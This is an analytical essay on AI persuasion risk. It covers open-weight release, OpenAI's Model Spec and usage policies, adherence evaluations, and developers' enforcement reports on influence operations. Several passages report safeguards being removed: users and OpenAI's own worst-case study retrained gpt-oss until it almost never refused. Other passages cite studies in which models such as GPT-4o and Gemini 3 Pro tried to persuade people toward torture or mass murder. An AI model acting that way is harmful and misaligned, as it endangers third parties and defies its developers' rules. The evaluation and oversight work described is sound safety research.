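After releasing an open-weight model, the developer can no longer withdraw access or see how people use it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could stop offering the model, but existing copies would keep working.

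Users of a downloaded model can also switch off any separate filter and retrain the model to stop refusing. Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. In the invented example above, the developer would stop none of the operations, and the average reach would rise to 3 million. Social media platforms could still remove the fake accounts, but would have to find them without the developer's records.

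Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that developers should set stricter triggers for open-weight models before release. Their framework, a joint project of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, takes limits on unacceptable outcomes from an earlier framework, including some for large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation. They also point out that users can remove marks that identify text or images as AI-generated, which makes manipulation campaigns cheaper and harder to trace. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer, quoted in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), makes a point that supports their conclusion. He argues that AI is no harder to regulate before development just because it is difficult to control afterward.

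### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025, less than four months after it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. The larger model can run on a single high-end graphics processor with 80 GB of memory and the smaller one on a machine with 16 GB, so a modest organization could operate either.

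OpenAI first tested the standard version of gpt-oss-120b in all three Tracked Categories and found that it did not reach the indicative thresholds for High. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the more demanding study that followed. In it, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of the model that an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars could produce.

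The team began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it on specialist data and taught it to search the web more effectively. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges. They did not train it for AI self-improvement, because the model was far from the High threshold and they thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

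OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High in either area. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. In simulated computer networks, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed an attack without hints. Retrained gpt-oss was generally the best open-weight model on the biology tests, but often by a small margin. The researchers did not retrain the competing models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. OpenAI also asked three outside reviewers to examine the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

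OpenAI did not include persuasion in the worst-case study, and the model card reports no test of how persuasive the models are. The closest result comes from a test of known jailbreaks, in a category combining abuse, disinformation and hate, where gpt-oss-120b gave acceptable responses 99.3% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 98.2%. These figures describe the models as released. Wallace and colleagues criticized earlier open-weight releases for relying on this kind of evidence, since an attacker can train the refusals away, and their own experiment showed that such training can remove refusals almost entirely.

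OpenAI published a usage policy for the models but could do little to enforce it against someone running a downloaded copy. It therefore lacked a reliable way to stop misuse after this release, even though it had no check on persuasion before it.

The practical damage was probably small. Competing open-weight models could already write plausible political comments, so gpt-oss may have given influence operations little that they lacked. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models on biology and could have done the same for persuasion. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are limited, because a series of releases can each add very little and still bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

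### The case against a check before release

A check before release can harm people who would never misuse the model. Charities, health agencies, lawyers and political campaigners need persuasive writing. If a developer responded to a high persuasion score by holding back the model or making it refuse political topics, everyone would lose a useful tool because a few people might abuse it. Shavell identified this problem with uniform standards. It is worse for persuasion than for biological weapons, because far more people have good reasons to want a persuasive essay than advice on growing a dangerous virus.

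A threshold doesn't have to lead to such a blunt response. OpenAI states in version 2 that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. A developer could release a persuasive model and limit automated bulk use without restricting individual writers. The choice of safeguard determines how much legitimate speech the developer restricts, though a company worried about bad publicity might well choose one that is too broad.

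A test of the model may also miss the source of the danger. Tse and colleagues point out that a model's risk can change with the setting where people use it, even if its abilities stay the same. An influence operation, for example, needs accounts, an audience and a platform that spreads its posts. A model that writes no better than an average person could do more harm when used by an organization with 50,000 established accounts than a brilliant model used by someone with no followers. Laboratory tests of persuasiveness would wrongly rank the brilliant model as the greater risk. Investigators who can see how an operation uses the model and where its posts go have better evidence.

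Delaying a release also has drawbacks, particularly for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues list outside audits, private use on local machines, adaptation to neglected languages and stronger cyberdefense among the benefits of releasing weights. One company's caution may also postpone misuse only briefly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. After that, people can download a substitute, which weakens the case for account bans at closed developers as much as the case for thresholds.

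These objections mostly support using both methods, which is also the usual result in Shavell's model. If liability still has some force, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because liability leads the more dangerous parties to do more than the minimum. The regulator has to rely on the standard alone when liability is too weak to change anyone's behavior. For persuasion, this reasoning favors a fairly light check on models that the developer hosts and can police, and a stricter one before the developer releases a model's weights.

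## What do the replacement rules forbid, and do models follow them?

When OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, it left political persuasion to two rules and their enforcement. A rule in the Model Spec limits what the model may write, and a clause in the usage policy limits what customers may do with the model. The two rules cover different conduct, so a political campaign can break the usage policy without asking the model to break the Spec.

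### What the model may not write

OpenAI's rule against "the targeted manipulation of political views" is older than the removal of persuasion. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the platform-level rules of the February 2025 version, when platform was the highest level. By October 27, 2025, it was a root rule, so no customer could override it.

The October 2025 version prohibits the model from providing advice, instructions or content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups. OpenAI's examples are a campaign ad that plays on young Americans' fears about the Chinese Communist Party and a letter urging 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. The model may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, party or candidate, as long as the content doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular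 person or group.

Two of OpenAI's worked examples show which requests for political persuasion the model should fulfill. In the first, a user asks for a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in the election, and the model should write it. In the second, a user asks for social media posts that will stir anti-government feeling among 18-to-25-year-olds in Great Britain by stressing their economic anxieties. The model should decline, but it can offer posts about personal finance and the British economy for a general audience instead.

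In a third, harder example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters, who cares about AI policy and is leaning toward Candidate X, asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI wants the model to give him general arguments for the other candidate and information relevant to his interests, but not persuasion tailored to him. Otherwise, OpenAI explains, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. A flat refusal also violates the rules. Yet OpenAI's example of a compliant answer includes a passage addressed to him as a parent of young daughters, so the difference between relevant information and tailored persuasion is small.

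The rule depends mainly on targeting, which makes it a poor match for harmful manipulation. It could block an accurate leaflet about student debt written to win over young voters, if a grader decided that the leaflet exploited their worries. It doesn't clearly cover a false story aimed at a whole country, although other parts of the Spec might. It's also unclear how broad a "group" can be. One request OpenAI forbids is for a strategy to turn Indian voters against their government, and India has more than 900 million registered voters. With an audience that broad, OpenAI may object more to the request for a strategy than to the choice of audience.

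OpenAI justifies the rule by saying that its models' growing ability to persuade people calls for caution. It also says it is looking for ways to let the models engage with more political content. Both statements make sense, but the Spec contains no measurement that OpenAI could use to decide when to tighten the rule or when it could safely relax it.

The public doesn't fully agree with OpenAI about where the limits should be. When OpenAI compared people's judgments with rankings that GPT-5 Thinking produced by applying the Spec, the two matched about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around limits on speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Any rule about politics will draw some disagreement, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep the root rule narrow.

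### What the customer may not do

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect two days after that version of the Spec, are much broader. Customers may not use OpenAI's services for political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or "demobilization activities", which presumably means discouraging people from voting or taking part in politics. The same part of the policy bans manipulation, deceit, impersonation and spam.

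The table applies both documents to five cases. The last column is an interpretation of a policy that defines none of its political terms.

| Case | Model Spec, October 2025 | Usage policy, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A student requests a speech for Candidate X as homework | Write it | Allowed |
| Candidate X's campaign requests the same speech | Write it | Forbidden |
| Someone requests posts that play on young Britons' economic fears | Decline, and offer a general version | Forbidden as manipulation |
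| A voter asks for arguments tailored to changing his own mind | Give general arguments only | Probably allowed |
| Someone requests ordinary political comments one at a time and posts them under false identities | Usually nothing to decline | Forbidden as deceit or impersonation |

In the second and fifth cases, the model can follow its rule while the customer breaks the policy. The model then has no reason to refuse, so only monitoring and investigation can enforce the policy. In the fourth case, by contrast, the model withholds something that the customer is probably free to ask for.

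The gap between the two documents is deliberate. OpenAI describes the Spec as covering the model rather than the whole product, with usage policies, monitoring and enforcement as further layers. Legitimate demand for persuasive writing is a good reason for the model's rule to be narrower, but the effectiveness of the ban on campaigning then depends on OpenAI's ability to detect campaigning.

OpenAI has previously replaced advance checks with monitoring. According to the policy's change log, it once reviewed the applications that customers built on its models, and in February 2021 it clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts. In October 2022, it stopped making developers wait for approval. Two weeks later, it dropped the requirement to register applications and said it would look for violations with automated and manual methods instead. The earlier review wasn't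 a capability threshold, because it examined customers' products rather than the model's abilities. But it let OpenAI ask what an application was for before anyone used it, and that information isn't available to a model when it is asked to write a speech.

### The October 2026 Spec and other developers' rules

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's reorganization of the Spec in October 2026 left its "red-line principles" unchanged, and the new version is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. In one of these principles, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or scaled manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes. The promise is broader than the political rule because it covers scale. But it is a commitment by the company, and a model answering one request can't judge scale.

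The new version does add an instruction that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. This could matter for political work as models increasingly hand parts of a job to other AI agents. OpenAI also wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. However, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz mainly complained that the answers in many of the new examples are too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Political targeting has many difficult cases, and Mowshowitz would presumably want more examples like the father of two daughters in the 2025 version.

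Anthropic's equivalent of the Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October 2026 changes may have widened the contrast. A model trained on character has to judge for itself whether a targeted political letter would do harm, while OpenAI's model has a specific ban to apply. Judgment may handle unforeseen cases better, but outside testers have less to check it against.

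Anthropic's usage policy is also more permissive than OpenAI's on ordinary politics. In September 2025, Anthropic replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower bans on deceiving voters, disrupting democratic processes, and targeting voters for campaigns. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bars misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes that are meant to deceive, but has no general ban on campaigning. A campaign that openly used a model to draft an honest speech would therefore break OpenAI's policy but probably not Anthropic's or Google's. All three companies forbid a network of fake voters, so the differences matter more to legitimate campaigns than to covert ones.

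Google has no current counterpart to the Model Spec. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Chan counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as having published such a document. Google DeepMind wrote rules for a 2022 research chatbot called Sparrow, but Chan says it is unclear whether they still apply to its models. Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

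### How well do models follow the Spec?

OpenAI released some early results on adherence alongside the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, which it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. A full set of tests followed in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short scoring guide, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

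| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models clearly do better than GPT-4o, partly because OpenAI wrote some of the rules after training the older models. The improvement stalled after GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the scores give a formatting rule the same weight as a safety rule.

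These tests provide little evidence about political manipulation. Guo and Wolfe report scores for whole sections of the Spec, not for each rule, and fewer than three conversations on average test each clause. The conversations also represent simple everyday use, with no attempt to trick the model, so a model could score 100% and still help a determined influence operation. Guo and Wolfe present the tests as a complement to the older safety evaluations that inform OpenAI's release decisions, and they don't specify a score that would delay a release.

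An independent audit did cover the political rule. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For OpenAI, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test prompts for each of 46 statements from the Spec, 920 in all. AI judges then decided whether each response complied. The main measure used each developer's own model as the judge, on the reasonable view that a developer's models should at least satisfy its rules by that model's judgment. On this measure, Anthropic scored about 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. Google's score is based on the old Sparrow rules, which stood in for a Google specification.

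GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. The lower score is the most direct evidence about the rule that replaced the persuasion threshold, and it is unfavorable but weak. With only 20 prompts, a model that truly complied 70% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. Ahmed and colleagues also chose prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad responses, so the score doesn't estimate how often GPT-4.1 broke the rule in normal use.

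A low score may reflect a badly worded rule. Most models scored poorly on preventing imminent harm, and the researchers found that the judges had marked down responses for explaining how to perform CPR. The Spec called for a disclaimer and generic advice, and the judges applied its wording literally even though CPR could save a life. Judges could make a similar mistake with the political rule, for example by treating any mention of a voter's age as targeting.

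### Do judges agree on what the Spec requires?

The evidence suggests that models often don't follow the rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two worthwhile values, such as following instructions and giving honest business advice. They measured how much the responses of 12 models disagreed. Three AI judges from different companies then checked samples of responses from five OpenAI models against the Spec. A response failed if at least two judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

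In a random sample of requests, all five OpenAI models passed on 76% and all five failed on 1.1%. On requests that Zhang and colleagues picked because the models disagreed strongly, all five passed on 18% and all five failed on 5.1%. The researchers argue that when such varied responses all fail, this suggests a fault in the Spec, because a clear document should allow at least one of them.

Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Their kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. The failure rate therefore depended heavily on how the judges' verdicts were combined. On the requests with the most disagreement, all five OpenAI models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough.

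Such disagreement makes it harder to use a behavior rule as a measurable trigger. The judges were AI models and the requests were deliberately difficult, so the result probably understates agreement on ordinary cases. But whether OpenAI had to act would depend on the difficult cases, and the political rule relies on terms such as "manipulate" and "exploit", which are easy to disagree about.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, question whether disagreement among models reveals much about the Spec. Two models may behave differently because their developers trained them differently, and a contradiction that every model resolves the same way produces no disagreement. The researchers therefore examined the text itself, dividing the Spec into 405 rules, 190 of them at root level, and using an AI model to search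 for pairs at the same level that no response could satisfy together. The model identified 13 possible contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five.

The five involved legal constraints, changes to code, requests for output without commentary, fictional portrayals, and reassurance that turns into flattery. None concerned political manipulation. The search could have missed others, but its results suggest that the political rule's main problem is more likely to be vagueness than contradiction with other root rules. A search for contradictions isn't designed to find vagueness.

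### Will models persuade people to do harm?

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would try to persuade someone of a harmful belief, regardless of whether they succeeded. The model being tested was told to argue for a statement, GPT-4o played a person who doubted it, and another copy of GPT-4o judged whether each message attempted to persuade. The 600 statements fell into six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as torture and mass murder. The judge's labels matched those of human researchers 84% of the time.

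The most important finding is that GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with the plainly harmful acts, but when told to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried in 59 of 100 cases. OpenAI had evidently trained it to recognize a dangerous task when a user asks for help with it, but not when a user asks it to persuade someone else to do it. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the responses clearly violate OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's own policies.

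In their follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated the test on newer models. The table gives approximate rates for the plainly harmful category.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 59% | GPT-5.1: near zero |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus: 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: near zero |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 35% | Gemini 3 Pro: 90%, or 25% when set to reason at length |

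OpenAI and Anthropic showed that a developer can almost eliminate this behavior. Google's results rose and fell from version to version with no overall trend, so a good result for one model is weak evidence of how its successor will do. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, did better than Gemini 3 Pro.

This comparison suggests that a capability threshold doesn't guarantee better behavior. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation under its frontier safety framework and also found it more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but saw no evidence that it was more effective. OpenAI had no such threshold, and its model refused almost everything in this category. The companies differ in many other ways, so the results don't show that thresholds weaken refusals. But they show that a model's inclination to manipulate is separate from its ability to do so, and a developer that sets a threshold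 only for ability could release a model that readily tries to manipulate people but is not unusually good at it.

The improvement at OpenAI was also narrower than the near-zero figure suggests. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of persuasion requests about conspiracy theories and weakening human control, though earlier models had refused almost none. In the original study, most models would also argue for almost any controversial social or political position. Much of that is legitimate, since the Spec allows persuasive political writing. But the models were instructed to persuade one particular person, starting from that person's own reasoning. This comes close to the tailored political persuasion that OpenAI forbids. Whether it breaks the rule depends on whether answering someone's stated objections counts as manipulation or ordinary debate.

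### Why is a content rule hard to apply to influence operations?

All of these tests evaluate a model by its response to a request or a conversation. The deception in an influence operation usually lies in who posts the text, under what name and how many times, so a single request may contain nothing for the model to refuse.

Refusing every request that shows a warning sign can block far more ordinary users than influence operations. Suppose one in every 1,000 requests for a short political comment comes from an influence operation, and some warning sign appears in half of the operations' requests and in 2% of everyone else's. Out of a million requests, a model that refused whenever the sign appeared would turn away 500 from operations and 19,980 from ordinary users, or about 40 ordinary users' requests for each one from an operation. The operations would still get the other 500 comments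 they asked for.

The same sign is far more useful to an investigator who can see a whole account. It would appear about 100 times in 200 of these requests from an operation's account, but only about four times in 200 from an ordinary user's. The investigator could easily tell the two apart, even though the model could not from any single request. Real signs would be less independent from one request to the next than this example assumes, and an operation can divide its work among accounts, but monitoring can still use evidence that a rule about individual responses must leave out.

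Models are gaining some of that wider view. The October 2026 Spec has new guidance on using past conversations and memories, so a model might notice that one user keeps asking for comments in the voices of different voters. It still wouldn't see the operation's other accounts, or what happens to the comments on social media. A model that treated frequent writing about politics as suspicious would also be a poor assistant for journalists and campaigners.

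The October 2025 Spec makes an exception for limited requests to translate, paraphrase or correct restricted material that the user supplies. The model should comply as long as it adds nothing harmful. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text and that many simpler tools could do the same job. The exception covers private information and probably targeted political messages, which OpenAI places in the same part of the Spec. If so, the model should help an organization put its own propaganda into fluent English, and only the usage policy would forbid this.

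## How well does enforcement against influence operations work?

A model answering one request can rarely recognize an influence operation, so enforcing a ban depends on investigators who can see whole accounts. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the operations the two companies caught reached few people, but neither company has estimated how many it misses.

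### How does an investigation run?

Investigations often start when the developer's classifiers flag a conversation or a search of many conversations finds patterns of misuse. Anthropic credits both methods for the cases in its first threat report, published in March 2025. Other investigations start with outside tips. Anthropic's own monitoring and investigations found seven of the nine influence operations it reported in September 2026, and the other two came from tips by OpenAI and INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates Russia's Wagner mercenary group.

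Investigators then work out which accounts and websites belong together. Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single Claude account because the sites shared a hosting setup. Investigators also search the web for text the model wrote. A match proves the operator published the text, which investigators cannot tell from the conversation alone.

Identifying the people responsible is often harder, though operators sometimes give themselves away. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the operators of three Iranian accounts used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They then told Claude where they worked and had it produce documents with their institutions' branding. OpenAI could say only that an Iranian network it exposed in October 2026 looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire.

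Finally, the developer bans the accounts, adjusts its detection systems to look for similar behavior, and often publishes a report. Because it cannot delete a fake Facebook page itself, it also passes details such as account names and web addresses to social media companies, and sometimes to the authorities. Anthropic can see an operator planning and drafting content but cannot follow the operation once the content is published, while a social media company can see the published content but not the earlier work.

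### What does the Breakout Scale measure?

Both companies rate an operation's impact on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure from the American think tank Brookings. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains the scale's lowest and highest categories, and the companies' ratings illustrate the rest.

| Category | How far the content spread | Example from 2026 reports |
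|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Kenyan operator's batches of 50 supposedly spontaneous political posts |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | A Turkish company's network of about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake Malaysian news site |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Posts for the Russian network Rybar on X and Telegram |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Articles by an invented academic on African news sites |
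| 5 | A response from a prominent figure | A Russian hoax about Ukraine that drew in a Polish politician |
| 6 | A policy response, violence or other concrete action | None |

The scale records the farthest point that an operation's content reached, which can be a poor guide to the size of its audience. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) put the operation at the top of Category 3 because no mainstream outlet had amplified its content. An operation defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina reached the low end of Category 4. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites had published some of its articles.

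Follower counts can mislead investigators. In an operation called "Vague Focus", one X account had 17,000 followers, but it had posted for three days in 2014 under another name and then posted nothing for almost a decade. OpenAI noted that this pattern is typical of accounts that operators have taken over from someone else.

A low rating also doesn't rule out harm to individuals. Anthropic gave Category 2 to a network linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. One operator had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate him, and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was involved. The network also compiled profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories. The danger to those people depended little on how many others saw the network's posts.

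### What happened when ChatGPT refused to help?

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterward became Japan's prime minister. The user wanted to spread negative comments, send politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, and stir up anger about the cost of living, but the model refused to help.

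At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI searched for a hashtag mentioned in the report and found it on several platforms alongside memes attacking Takaichi, none of which appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

OpenAI banned the account but did not say when. The user evidently still had access about two weeks after making a plainly forbidden request. OpenAI may not have noticed the request by then, or it may have kept watching to learn more. The user's reports turned out to be valuable because they described 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts, and a wider effort to silence critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad.

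The campaign against Takaichi attracted almost no attention. No YouTube video that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. One unit's wider work also did poorly by the user's own figures, with fewer than 150 of its more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms (less than 0.3%) receiving over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI gave no Breakout rating, and it took the user's claims about harassment more seriously. According to those claims, some dissidents had become less active or given up entirely.

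The refusal and the ban took away one of the operation's tools, but the operators had others. OpenAI probably achieved more by exposing the operation, since dissidents and social media companies could then learn its methods.

### How did fake experts get into real publications?

Operators have had more success with news sites than with fake social media accounts. In a case OpenAI named "No Bell", someone probably in Russia used ChatGPT to write articles that praised Russia's role in Africa and criticized Ukraine and the West. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from Meta, which removed the operation's Facebook pages. One page had about 3,000 followers, and three new ones had almost none.

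African news sites, however, had published many of the articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he existed. It rated the operation at the low end of Category 4 and did not report how long it had run.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two more ambitious efforts. In "Bogus Bylines", Iranian operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI rated the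 articles Category 4 and the operators' social media comments, which drew little engagement, Category 2.

The operators therefore placed articles for about 15 months. They may not have used ChatGPT from the beginning, so OpenAI may have taken less time than that to detect them. Still, 15 months is a long time for an operation that had to keep deceiving editors.

The Russian operation in the same report, "Dark Clark", received OpenAI's first Category 5 rating. Its operators ran a fake research center in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators said that in May 2026 they posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War.

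A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Polish news report on the event then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's supporters from entry. OpenAI warned against taking all the operators' claims at face value, because they also took credit for events they had not caused.

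The operators of Dark Clark mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. They generated some fake documents and audio scripts, but in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material. The school hoax needed only a plausible email, so a less persuasive model would probably not have prevented it. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the Russians caught.

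Linvill thought AI had done much more for the Iranians, because it gave them prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He said such an operation would have struggled to do this a few years earlier. Bogus Bylines is therefore a better test than Dark Clark of whether a developer can stop its model from making influence operations more effective. The operation's long run doesn't reflect well on enforcement by any of the companies whose services it used.

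### How quickly did Anthropic stop influence for hire?

Some operators run influence campaigns for paying clients. In 2025, Anthropic banned one who had used Claude to run more than 100 social media bot accounts that promoted clients' political narratives. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic traced a larger operation to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency.

LKM's operation used Claude to write articles, and rewrite journalists' work with a political slant, for about 70 fake local news sites. It sometimes gave the same story opposite slants for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 300 fake X accounts promoted them. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2 because it found little engagement from real people.

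The dates suggest that Anthropic did not disrupt the network especially early, although Anthropic states that it acted early, before the network could build an audience. The operators created most of their fake commenters in June and July 2025. On September 11, their sites published almost identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onward, so the network must have been publishing for at least 11 weeks before the ban, and the ban did not cause its failure to find readers during that time.

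### Does low reach show that enforcement works?

None of the first five influence operations that OpenAI reported, in 2024, scored above Category 2. Of the nine that Anthropic reported in 2026, one was in Category 1, three were in Category 2, three were in Category 3, one was in Category 4, and one was unrated. OpenAI's ratings in 2026 were more mixed.

| Operation | Month reported | OpenAI's rating |
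|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", defending the alleged cult leader | February | Low 4 |
| "No Bell" | February | Low 4 |
| "Fish Food", posts for Rybar | February | High 3 |
| China's "cyber special operations" | February | None given |
| Two China-based campaigns on US technology policy | June | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community | August | Low 3 |
| "Dark Clark" | October | 5 |
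| "Bogus Bylines" | October | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

Four of these nine operations reached mainstream media or went further. These are too few cases to show that enforcement is getting worse. OpenAI may be finding more sophisticated operations than before, or choosing more interesting ones to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that the cases it publishes are its most notable ones and do not represent typical misuse.

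The ratings support the argument that a developer can tolerate this kind of misuse while learning from it, because the typical operation does little harm. But they are weak evidence about the effect of bans. The campaign against Takaichi failed without ChatGPT, and LKM's sites failed while they still had access to Claude. Social media companies also remove accounts on their own. The Chinese user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi campaign's accounts within days.

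An operation's reach seems to depend more on its existing audience than on its text. The main user in the Rybar case had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Banning the ChatGPT user did not take away either account's followers.

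Bans can also come too late for an election. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write articles and spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's parliamentary election on September 28, 2025. Judging by the period Anthropic's report covers, the ban came at least two months after the vote. The harm may have been slight, since the one Telegram post Anthropic matched exactly had about 2,000 views. But Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

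In a related case, independent researchers published their findings before OpenAI did. In August 2025, the Rybar user generated comments promoting an article about Moldova from an outlet called REST Media. Five days before Moldova's election, the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online influence campaigns, published evidence linking REST Media to Rybar. OpenAI described the user's work for REST Media in February 2026. It may have banned the accounts much earlier, but only the lab's report came out in time for voters to learn about the connection.

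### Do banned operators come back?

Some influence operations resume after enforcement. In October 2024, OpenAI disrupted "Stop News", a Russian operation that ran fake news outlets aimed at Africa and the United Kingdom. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the operators had returned to ChatGPT and were promoting the same outlets. They had also started making videos with other companies' AI tools. They sometimes used ChatGPT to write the instructions for those tools, so OpenAI could see them preparing a video but could not block it.

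The earlier exposure may have had some effect. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, found that the operation used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published their findings. The new campaign was also small. Its main X account had 172 followers, and although one video received 63,300 views, OpenAI saw no sign that people shared the videos more widely.

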